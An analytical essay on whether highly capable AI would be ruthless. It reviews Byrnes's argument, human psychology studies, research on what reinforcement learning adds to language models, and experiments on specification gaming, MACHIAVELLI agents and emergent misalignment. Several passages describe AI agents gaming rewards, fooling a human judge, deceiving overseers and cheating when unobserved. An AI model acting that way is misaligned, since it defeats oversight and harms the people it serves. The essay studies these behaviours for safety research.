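Whether a player who cares only about money should cooperate can depend on the chance of another round. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 a round, mutual betrayal pays each 1, and betraying a cooperator pays 5. The partner cooperates until betrayed, then always betrays. If the chance of another round is always 75%, the game lasts four rounds on average. Steady cooperation then earns an average of 12, while betrayal from the start earns 5 in the first round and an average of 3 over the rest, for a total of 8, so the player should cooperate. If the chance is 25%, the game lasts one and a third rounds on average.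 Cooperation then earns 4 and betrayal about 5.3, so the player should betray.

The clever participants behaved much as that player would, which suggests that calculation mostly explains their cooperation. It doesn't prove that they lacked concern for their partners, because a kind person may also stop cooperating if they expect to be betrayed. The researchers also grouped people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes warmth and consideration for others. More agreeable groups cooperated more at first, but the effect faded. Intelligence had a lasting effect when a short-run gain led to a larger long-run loss.

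The same may be true of people who care little about others. *Psychopathy* (2016), a study of undergraduates, found some support for the idea that intelligence protects against antisocial behaviour in people high in psychopathic traits. Perhaps the more intelligent ones foresaw the trouble they would get into. If so, they behaved well for much the same reason as the ruthless shop agent under close supervision, which trades honestly because the chance of detection is 90%. Neither result is a reason to expect a capable agent to behave well when nobody can punish it.

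### From one species to machines

If a hundred shop agents had planners of very different quality, and their designers gave each agent a weight on harm, w, of about 1 without checking how good its planner was, the correlation between planning ability and w among these agents would be close to zero. That result would be valid, but we could infer nothing from it about the w that another designer would choose.

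The human studies have a similar limit. Everyone in them has a human brain, and nearly everyone grew up among people. The studies can measure how intelligence and callousness vary among people who share that design, but not what the design itself contributes, because nobody in the sample lacks it. They also cover a narrow range of ability. Even if w stayed the same, a far better planner could find harmful plans with gains large enough to outweigh it, as the strong planner did with its third plan.

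Human psychopaths may not be a good guide to ruthless machines either. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and found that those higher in psychopathy and Machiavellianism consistently did worse at their jobs. This may not mean that ruthlessness itself makes an agent less effective, because other traits of psychopaths could contribute. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes speculates that the people we usually call sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal, and elsewhere he attributes their boredom and thrill-seeking to this. An AI could lack concern for others without being bored or impulsive.

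The correlations are useful mainly as evidence against the claims that intelligence by itself makes minds kind or that it makes them cruel. To learn whether a machine would share human restraint, we need to know what causes that restraint in people.

### A reward for other people's approval

Byrnes offers an explanation in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He thinks the brain learns partly by reinforcement, with a built-in reward function that scores dozens of things, such as pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. One part of this function, which he calls *Approval Reward*, responds to other people. If Zoe and I are paying attention to each other, I feel good when she seems pleased and bad when she seems upset, so I want her to like me and what I'm doing.

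The reward also fires when Zoe isn't there and I only imagine what she would think. Byrnes believes this happens to most people thousands of times a day. As a result, they take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching.

He argues that an ordinary reward wouldn't have this effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. Because the reward depends on what she sees, he expects the robot to develop something like a desire to be noticed following the rules, and to deceive her when that works better. Approval Reward depends instead on the person's own thoughts, so hiding the deed from Zoe doesn't get rid of the bad feeling.

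*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the example of a spider to show how a reward can depend on thoughts. The brain generalises before it issues the reward signal, so merely believing that a spider is nearby feels bad. If the brain punished us only for seeing a large spider, we could feel better by closing our eyes. The equivalent change in the shop would be to replace a penalty for detected harm with a penalty for any harm the agent knows it has done. Cheating would then score 90 again at w = 1, however well the agent hid the harm.

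But people can fool themselves, and Byrnes thinks a related reward, for sympathy, encourages self-deception. Someone else's suffering makes us feel bad, so we may help, but we may also look away or decide that the person is fine. If the shop agent could persuade itself that the harm was less than 30 units instead of 40, it would cheat.

Approval Reward would also explain why people differ from the agents in arguments about power-seeking. Häggström's paperclip maximiser judges any new goal by its current goal, so it never has reason to switch. Byrnes thinks our sense of which desires are worth having comes mostly from what would impress our friends and idols, so we can welcome a change in our goals if they would admire it. He gives the example of an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor in 15 years. She has never been a doctor, so she can't have learned from that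 reward. He thinks the pride she feels now keeps her going. If he is right, even our long-range planning depends on other people's opinions more than a machine's might.

He also applies the idea to institutions. He thinks about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, and that when almost all judges, police officers and tax officials are like that, they have a reasonable chance of catching the rest. He points out that nation-builders can't make a corrupt, low-trust society work like Switzerland by giving it a good constitution. So even if laws work tolerably well among people, that doesn't mean they would restrain a population of ruthless AIs, which would have no honest majority to enforce them.

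This account's link to everyday experience is persuasive, and other researchers have reached a similar view of pride. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, whom Estrada quotes in an article for the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes pride as "an internal reward" that draws us towards acts that make others value us. The proposed brain mechanism is much more speculative. Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy, and he suspects that they are among hundreds of unstudied groups in the hypothalamus.

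One reader of *Social drives 2* objected that a desire for approval would lead me to punish a dishonest person only if I already knew that this impresses people who value honesty, and that it can't explain how anyone learned this before such punishments existed. Byrnes suggested that they began with ordinary conflicts. For example, a girl who wants pizza gets angry when her sister's campaign for sushi is about to spoil her evening. Once everyone has learned that anger at an act is a sign of disliking it, people can use anger to show that they disapprove of something. The reader found this plausible.

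Byrnes doesn't expect an AI built on reinforcement learning to have Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, and he says nobody knows how to do that. He also has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in such an AI. One reader worried that the AI might alter the internal judge, which people can't easily do. Another reader claimed to have done this by replacing the imagined audience with a fictional character of their own choosing. That reader began to feel proud of acting in their own interest, and later found that the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is a single self-report, but it shows what could go wrong if an AI could choose whose approval counts.

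Another reader doubted that people are the right comparison, because evolution gave us many serious flaws. This reader thought the history of engineering complex systems to behave predictably was a better guide to what developers could achieve.

### Selection for good allies

The commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* who proposed using other AIs as honesty judges argued that no special circuit was needed, because the pressure to seem like a good ally was enough to make most people sincere. Some people are sociopaths, so evolution could evidently have made more of us that way. The commenter compared becoming sincere under this pressure to joining a cult, where the best way to signal deep commitment is to become a true believer. Similarly, if ruthless men tricked women into relationships and then left, women would get better at checking for commitment, and men would evolve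 signs of it that are hard to fake.

The commenter added that pretending to care about friends while exploiting them would leave a person with fewer deep friendships. Byrnes called this close to circular, because a shallow friendship is a loss only to someone who wanted a deep one. His reply is fair if friendship is valuable only for its own sake, but deep friendships also bring help and protection, which a ruthless person who is bad at faking them would lose.

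Byrnes's main reply is still that evolution selected among reward functions, while AI programmers write theirs. Even so, the two accounts of human restraint are compatible. Pressure to be a convincing ally could explain why evolution favoured Approval Reward, which could in turn have made people sincere. The accounts conflict over AI, because the commenter thinks the pressure is enough and Byrnes thinks the reward function is essential. To settle this, we would need to know whether training an AI to seem trustworthy tends to produce concern or pretence. We can't infer that from human evolution, which happened only once and used a different learning process.

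*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* offers some support for the commenter's side. It argues that evolution gave people at least one abstract long-term aim, social status, and that they use their intelligence to work out what status means in very different surroundings. So a crude outer process can instil an aim that survives new circumstances. But the essay doesn't conclude that alignment is easy, and a desire for status is very different from kindness. People may seek status by curing diseases or by conquering their neighbours, depending on whom they want to impress.

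### Cruelty in history

Another commenter rejected the premise that people mostly aren't ruthless, citing Caesar's conquest of Gaul, the Belgian Congo, the First World War, the Soviet Union and factory farming. Byrnes answered that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies isn't a ruthless sociopath in the ordinary sense, because a ruthless sociopath doesn't care about anyone.

The commenter replied that people have often been cruel to those who weren't enemies, because it was convenient or fun, and guessed that between 10% and 90% of people in history routinely took part in practices that showed callous disregard for life. On this view, only very particular incentives confine human cruelty mostly to enemies and people out of sight.

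Byrnes then described Alice, a retired hospice nurse whose only daughter, Beth, is dying. A blizzard has cut them off, and nobody will ever know what Alice does. She could torture Beth out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or comfort her. He predicted that more than 90% of people in Alice's place would comfort her. The commenter accepted that people do care about each other as an end in itself, but thought this concern was usually too weak to compete with other motives. The commenter also noted that Byrnes had chosen a parent and child, and that many people decide not to look after their own ageing parents.

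I would expect most readers to share Byrnes's prediction, yet it shows only that concern exists in one of the closest human relationships.

 It says little about how people treat strangers, whose suffering they find easier to ignore.

Byrnes's own theory helps explain how both of them could be right. In *Social drives 1*, he proposes that the brain marks each person as more of a friend or more of an enemy, so that a friend's suffering feels bad and an enemy's feels good. Sympathy also fails if we see the other person as unimportant, stop seeing them as a person or don't think about them. Someone can therefore comfort a dying daughter and help run a slave plantation without any change in their underlying drives.

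A person who enjoys an enemy's pain isn't indifferent to it, so "ruthless" is the wrong word for them, but that makes the enemy no safer. Byrnes agrees that an AI could be callous and cruel towards people without being a ruthless sociopath. Giving an AI drives like ours would protect us only if it kept treating us as friends, or at least as people who matter.

A third commenter thought that even people who aren't sociopaths are often fairly ruthless when they hold a lot of power and can get away with it. Byrnes said the way to find out was to study people who had held absolute power, but offered no opinion on the answer. Most of us have never held such power, so our good behaviour is weaker evidence about how an AI with human-like motives would act if nobody could stop it.

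### What people expect of intelligent machines

The same commenter suspected that most people would say smarter humans are more ruthless. Myers and Everett, who found that people infer an AI's morality from its intelligence, also have data on humans. In one of their experiments, 695 British participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Participants expected Tom or OmegaAI to be more moral if they had read that experts rated his or its intelligence as extremely high rather than very low.

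This inference could have been harmless, since understanding moral norms takes some intelligence and a more intelligent agent might well know more about right and wrong. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about *moral competence*, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and *moral motivation*, such as wanting to help others and avoid hurting them. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals were.

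People still expected greater intelligence to strengthen moral motivation in both humans and AI. In one experiment, 362 participants judged either a human, Tom, or an AI, OmegaAI, that began with low intelligence and became far more intelligent through a scientific breakthrough. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. Trust in the AI rose by about 1.05 standard deviations, while trust in Tom hardly changed. Another 365 people, asked directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, also expected stronger moral motivation in both.

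So participants drew the stronger moral conclusion about the machine, although they had less reason to. A clever person who depends on others has something to lose by mistreating them and probably has ordinary human feelings, while an AI may have no such feelings and nothing to lose.

Across the nine studies, higher intelligence sometimes made the AI seem more dangerous to participants, sometimes less, and sometimes made no clear difference. In the study that asked directly about change, people expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that these judgments reflect two opposing beliefs, that a more intelligent AI could do more harm and that it would be less inclined to.

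The participants were mainly British, and they judged short descriptions, not systems they had used. Earlier research found the opposite pattern for people who enhance their own minds with technology: superhuman ability made them seem less moral. So the belief may depend on who or what is intelligent and how it became intelligent.

Myers and Everett worry about how the belief could affect policy. If capable models behave well largely because developers spend money on safety training, people who attribute that behavior to intelligence may see less need to fund the training. Their trust would then be roughly right about today's models but could be misplaced in a more capable model with less safety training.

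## Whether today's AI gets its ability from imitating people

Byrnes thinks today's LLMs mostly behave well because they learned nearly all their abilities by imitating people, and picked up people's restraint along with their skills. If much of their ability now comes from RL instead, then by his argument they should be getting more ruthless. In a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he concedes that his view of where the abilities come from isn't obvious, and cites three 2025 studies that play down the role of RL.

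All three mainly compare a *base model*, which has had only pre-training, with a version that developers trained further with RL. The RL used problems, mostly in mathematics, whose answers a computer can check.

### What RL adds to a base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model many tries at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any try was right. If a model has a chance p of success on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

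1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one try at each problem, the RL model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 tries at each, the base model has a better than 99% chance of solving each problem, while the RL model can still solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a large base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. In one set of school problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved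 only rarely.

They concluded that RL made a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but didn't add new ones. *Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger AI's written solutions, did extend what the model could solve. They left open whether much more RL, or RL with many rounds of interaction, would do the same.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got similar gains with no further training. Their method makes a base model favour answers to which it already assigns a high probability. It does this by raising the probabilities to a power. If one answer is twice as likely as another, the fourth power makes it 16 times as likely. The model generates a draft, regenerates it from a random point, and keeps or discards the new version depending on the probability it assigns to each. This raised one model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 49.6%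 to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for RL. On programming problems it scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the RL version, which had trained only on mathematics.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models already have the habits of good reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. They sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that makes it write that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote the text, while the trained model determined when to apply each change. This closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between base and trained models for four RL-trained models, but only 11% for four distilled ones. When the researchers chose the kind of sentence at random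 instead, the method closed only 20% to 28% of the gap for the two RL-trained models they checked.

Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use habits it already has. But knowing when to use a habit is a large part of skill. Someone who can run every statistical test but never knows which one to use isn't a good statistician. The method also recovered only about 20% of the gap for a model trained on written demonstrations and then with RL, so the 76% may not apply to commercial models, which go through several kinds of training.

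The results on distillation also complicate Byrnes's use of the word "imitation". The distilled models imitated DeepSeek-R1, an AI trained with RL. A model can therefore learn by imitation something that no person demonstrated. It might also learn an AI's bad habits this way, so imitation is a reason to expect human restraint only if the model imitates restrained people.

### Newer studies

Results from 2026 support much of this picture but show some of its limits on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried Karan and Du's method on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and found no consistent gain. They then compared several ways of making a base model write more like its RL-trained version. In one, they used the RL model's first choice of *token* (a word or piece of a word) at the roughly 4% of points where it differed from the base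 model's, and left the rest to the base model.

| Who wrote the answer | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" as the RL model does | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, with about 4% of tokens from the RL model | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

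A few well-placed choices gave the base model nearly all of RL's gain. The fixed rule made the base model worse because it added pauses whether or not there was anything to check. In a larger run with 256 tries per problem, the base model and the RL model both scored about 61%, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the combination reached 67.5%. The RL model's choices were therefore more useful than one would expect from its own score at 256 tries.

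In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published RL models with the models they started from and separated three sources of improvement. The RL models more often finished an answer before running out of space, and they were more often right when they finished. The third source, solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and just 3.5% of those successes held up.

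Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling score at 256 tries can hide real progress. If a model solves a problem in one of eight tries, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't raise the 256-try score. But that training can make the model's answers less varied, so that it stops solving other problems. During ordinary RL, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight tries, the model beat the base model at 256 tries on difficult tests.

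Interaction may also matter. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions took more than one step, such as identifying a film's director and then finding the director's nationality. On 100 questions of this kind, the RL model solved five that the base model had missed in 64 tries, and missed one that the base model had solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion of ability. However, on 100 mathematics problems without the search tool, the RL model gained three and lost three, so the small gain on the search questions could be chance.

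*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by arguing that what RL can add depends on whether the starting model has the separate skills a task needs, and whether it ever combines them into a full solution. In small experiments, models that had mastered every skill still failed to learn a combination if no complete solution turned up during training. After a modest amount of teaching, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, which RL could then improve on. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) similarly reports that a model learned a new action only after enough groups of attempts in which that action won.

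RL in these experiments mostly made models better at using abilities they already had, though there was some sign that it can extend those abilities when combined with interaction or teaching. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that this is the general rule, and that RL helps create abilities when combined with search, interaction or new information. Leading developers combine RL with all three, on a far larger scale than any of the experiments, whose largest models had 32 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths).

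Byrnes's argument depends on whether RL has diluted the effects of pre-training so much that they hardly count. He points out that people who say RL dominates training usually mean that it uses more computing power than pre-training, which doesn't settle that question. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argues that a measure of how well models predict text misses much of what makes them capable. This counts against Byrnes's premise because it suggests that imitation doesn't explain all of their ability, but it doesn't show how much of the rest is due to RL.

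### Sharpening and conduct

Even if RL only strengthens behaviour that a base model already has, it can change how kindly the model behaves, because the base model learned from people's writing, which contains fraud and manipulation as well as honesty.

Suppose an AI agent learns to run a shop from shopkeepers' records, 2% of which show cheating, so it cheats 2% of the time. Its developers then train it by reinforcement learning on profit alone, where honest trading earns 100 and cheating earns 130. If each round of training changes how often the agent uses each strategy in proportion to its profit, the ratio of cheating to honest trading grows by a factor of 1.3 per round. After 15 rounds, the agent cheats more often than not, although it has learned nothing that the crooked shopkeepers didn't know.

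The studies of ability therefore can't explain by themselves why LLMs are mild. The explanation also requires that the rewards in training left the restraint LLMs learned from people mostly intact, or that developers kept reinforcing it. RL could extend a model's ability without making it less restrained, for example if a correct proof is the only way to earn the reward and finding one harms nobody.

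### The discoveries of autumn 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

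In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how many steps it takes to multiply matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Andreas Maier describes it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). OpenAI claims that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the usual school method. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2. The AI therefore can't have been repeating an answer that people had already found or the one they expected.

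AI has clearly gone beyond human data, if that means establishing things that no person knew. LLMs can therefore do more than rearrange known results. But Byrnes's sealed-box test is harder, because LLMs would have to invent one new field after another without human input.

The discoveries fall short of that in several ways. People chose the questions and had already built the fields that gave them meaning. A computer can check a proof once someone has written it in a suitable form, as OpenAI did for the matrix exponent. Most of the October problems needed only a single prompt, so the model didn't have to build on its own discoveries over a long period. Byrnes expects that long process to wear away what the model learned from people.

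LLMs in the box might do better than he suggests, at least in mathematics, if they had an automatic proof checker. They could discard their mistakes and might build on earlier results for a long time without drifting into nonsense. But they would still have to judge for themselves which definitions were worth inventing. The checker would also score proofs regardless of their effects on people, much as a chess program scores moves, so the danger would depend on whether the system could act outside mathematics.

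Models have done less well on tasks without a checker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference would be especially damaging in the sealed box, where LLMs would have to decide which of their own ideas to keep without an outside check. It supports Byrnes's prediction that their errors would build up.

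### Three results that would confuse Byrnes

The first of the three results that Byrnes said would confuse him is a mild model trained by RL alone, with no pre-training. None of the LLMs in these studies fits that description. Researchers call some of them "zero RL", but Yue and colleagues explain that this means applying RL directly to a pre-trained model, without first training it on written demonstrations.

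Developers have a practical reason to start with pre-training. A model choosing at random among 10,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10^40 tries on average, so RL would have no successes to reinforce. Developers would need a long series of easier tasks to get such a model started. Simple game-playing agents can learn from scratch, but an agent with no concept of people can't show whether it would treat them well. This result would be the most informative of the three, but it looks the least likely to arrive soon.

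The second is a mild model that no longer reasons in any recognisable language. The RL model that Zhang and colleagues studied is far from this. Its answers start in plain English with "Alright, I have this problem", and its output matches the base model's top-ranked token about 96% of the time.

Readable reasoning is an imperfect sign of how much RL has changed a model, because developers can add a training penalty that keeps the model's writing close to the original model's. Yue and colleagues tested such a penalty. If a model's reasoning did become unreadable, we would have to judge from its conduct alone whether it was mild, and a ruthless model that expects supervision can behave the same way as a restrained one.

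The third is RL regularly producing results that were astronomically unlikely under the base model, even with clever sampling. Individual token choices are nowhere near that improbable. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at the points where an RL model and its base model differed most, and found that only about 5% of the RL model's preferred tokens had a probability below 1% under the base model.

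But improvements at individual steps multiply over a long solution. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It has one chance in 10^100 of getting them all right. If RL raises its success at each step to 99%, it will complete the proof about 37% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that RL leads to new abilities in this way, by making the model better at steps it can already take, so that long solutions that were out of reach become possible.

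Byrnes's condition about clever sampling may rule this example out. If something could check every step, the base model could retry each step until it was correct, and would finish the proof after about 1,000 single-step attempts. Without a checker, the base model would find the same proof practically impossible. So whether a result counts depends on how much help the sampling method gets.

Repeated tries can't establish such tiny probabilities either. If a base model fails 1,000 times, we can be fairly confident that its chance of success on each try is below about 0.3%, but 0.3% is far more than one in 10^100. The matrix proof might be a result of the kind Byrnes described, but to find out, someone would have to estimate how likely the base version of that model was to produce it under the best available sampling methods.

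### How to test the prediction

If RL is now taking LLMs beyond what imitation can give them, the second of Byrnes's two alternatives applies, and he should expect LLMs to become more ruthless as RL contributes more. Counting misbehaving agents wouldn't be enough to test this, because a more capable agent finds more ways to cheat even if it cares about harm just as much as before. The shop agent did so when a better search turned up the third plan.

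A better test would compare versions of one model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. Researchers would first check whether later versions solve problems that earlier ones can't solve even with many tries and the best sampling methods. Then they would give every version the same opportunities to gain by harming someone, including some where it has good reason to think nobody is watching.

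If the later versions solved more problems but took these opportunities no more often, that would count against Byrnes. If they also took the opportunities more often, that would support him, although the researchers would have to check whether the cause was faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating. If the later versions solved nothing new, his claim about imitation would stand, but his prediction about what comes after imitation would still be untested.

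Character training could also keep the later versions mild. Byrnes could reply that he was describing what happens without it. But if ordinary character training kept working as RL took a model further beyond human knowledge, he would have to reconsider his claim that nobody knows how to prevent ruthlessness in such a system.

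## Experiments that change an AI's conduct while its ability stays the same

Versions of a model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning usually differ in both ability and conduct, so it is hard to tell why a later version cheats more. An engineer can avoid this problem in the shop agent by changing w, the weight on harm, without changing the planner. An LLM has no such setting, so researchers have instead changed what a model learns from, or what it sees while it works, and compared its conduct with that of a matched model. The reliability of these comparisons depends on the evidence that ability stayed the same.

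### Agents that play games

*Specification gaming* means satisfying an objective as literally stated without producing the result its designer wanted. In reinforcement learning, it is called reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) described about 60 cases they had collected at DeepMind. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over instead. Another agent learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person judging it thought it had grasped the object.

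Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. If they are right, the same algorithm would have stacked the blocks under a better reward, but a list of separate cases is less direct evidence of this than a matched comparison would be. They also expect small mistakes in the reward to matter more as algorithms improve. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt later found this in some of their simulations.

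Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It consists of 134 text-based games in which an agent reads a scene, picks an action from a list and earns points for reaching goals. Labels show which actions involve killing, stealing, deception and other harms. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical guardrails were the best at achieving their goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour.

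*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of agent on ten of the games. On the paper's scale, an agent that picks actions at random scores 100 for both violations and power-seeking.

| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| RL on points alone | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| RL with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
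| RL on points, then steered at each choice | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| LLM | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| LLM with an instruction to be ethical | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

The LLM, a small model from 2023, scored barely more points than random choice. Like the weak planner in the shop, it may have done little harm because it was bad at the games, so the table doesn't show that RL makes agents ruthless while imitation keeps them mild.

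The two agents in the second and third rows are a better match. The artificial conscience was a separate program that rated each action during training and subtracted a penalty from the value of any action it rated too harmful. The agent with the conscience kept 93% of the points, while its violations fell from 62% above the random level to 6% above. This is close to raising w. But the agents learned separately, so they may not have learned the games equally well.

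Steering avoids that problem because it doesn't change the trained agent. At each choice, it combines the agent's own preferences with the output of a program that recognises harmful actions. When the two were weighted equally, violations fell to the level of an agent acting at random, and points fell by almost half. The agent can't have forgotten how to play, since nobody retrained it. Its score fell for the same reason that the strong planner in the shop earns 100 instead of 130 at w = 1. To find out whether an agent has lost ability, researchers therefore have to test it on tasks where it has nothing to gain from doing harm.

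### Training on a narrow bad task

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. The examples were about 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

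*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that didn't have this effect: training on secure code, and training on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material. In the second control, the model still learned to write insecure code, but not as a way of harming the user.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using matched sets of good and bad answers on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Only the bad answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, the researchers suspect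 that training draws on something the model already represents.

Researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". When they strengthened the pattern in the ordinary model, it gave malicious answers. When they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, those models' answers improved. This method comes closer than retraining to changing conduct alone, because it leaves the connection strengths unchanged. The researchers limited the adjustment so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, but a model can lose some of its skill and still write coherent answers.

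Pre-training text depicts many criminals as well as honest people, so fine-tuning may only change which of these characters a model plays by default.

The effect varies by model. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) and found it consistently in only two, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). It can also depend on trivial features of the examples, such as their length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues gave a model bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice misaligned the model again.

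### Did ability stay the same?

Betley and colleagues' misaligned models scored lower than the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A lower score could reflect less knowledge or more lying, so this test alone can't separate ability from conduct.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured conduct and ability separately. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of bad examples and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out questions on the subject used in training. They also tested each model's ability to answer science questions, do school mathematics and follow instructions. For 12 of the 13 sets, they trained controls on the same questions with good answers, and the controls' conduct hardly changed.

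The main measure is how far training moved a model from its original rate of misconduct towards the worst possible rate, 100%. If a model misbehaved in 10% of its answers before training and 37% after, it moved 27 of a possible 90 percentage points, a shift of 0.3.

| Model | Shift towards misconduct | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
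| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Lost competence may explain some of Ministral's large shift, as Domingues and colleagues warn. Llama and Gemma-3-12B are better evidence because their conduct got much worse while their test scores hardly changed. Llama's abusive answers, for example, rose by about 31% of the possible increase, which a loss of knowledge wouldn't explain.

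The last column is less reassuring, because the six models whose conduct changed most all gave noticeably fewer coherent answers. "Coherent" here means only that an answer makes sense, not that the model pursues a goal consistently. The misconduct scores exclude incoherent answers, so they are based on a smaller and perhaps unusual set of answers. The near-zero shift for Qwen3.8-27B does not prove that its conduct is harder to change. Its design is unusual, and the fine-tuning method may have acted on too little of the model.

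*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) also reports no significant loss of general ability after deliberate misalignment, and in some cases a gain. It suggests that the misalignment training may have restored abilities that safety training had restricted. All these tests use short questions, so a model could keep its scores and still become worse at work that takes days.

Dubiński and colleagues avoided most of these doubts by comparing a model with itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The rest were harmless and had no fish. On ordinary questions the model gave no misaligned answers, and it matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The model's weights were the same in both cases, and the question differed by one word.

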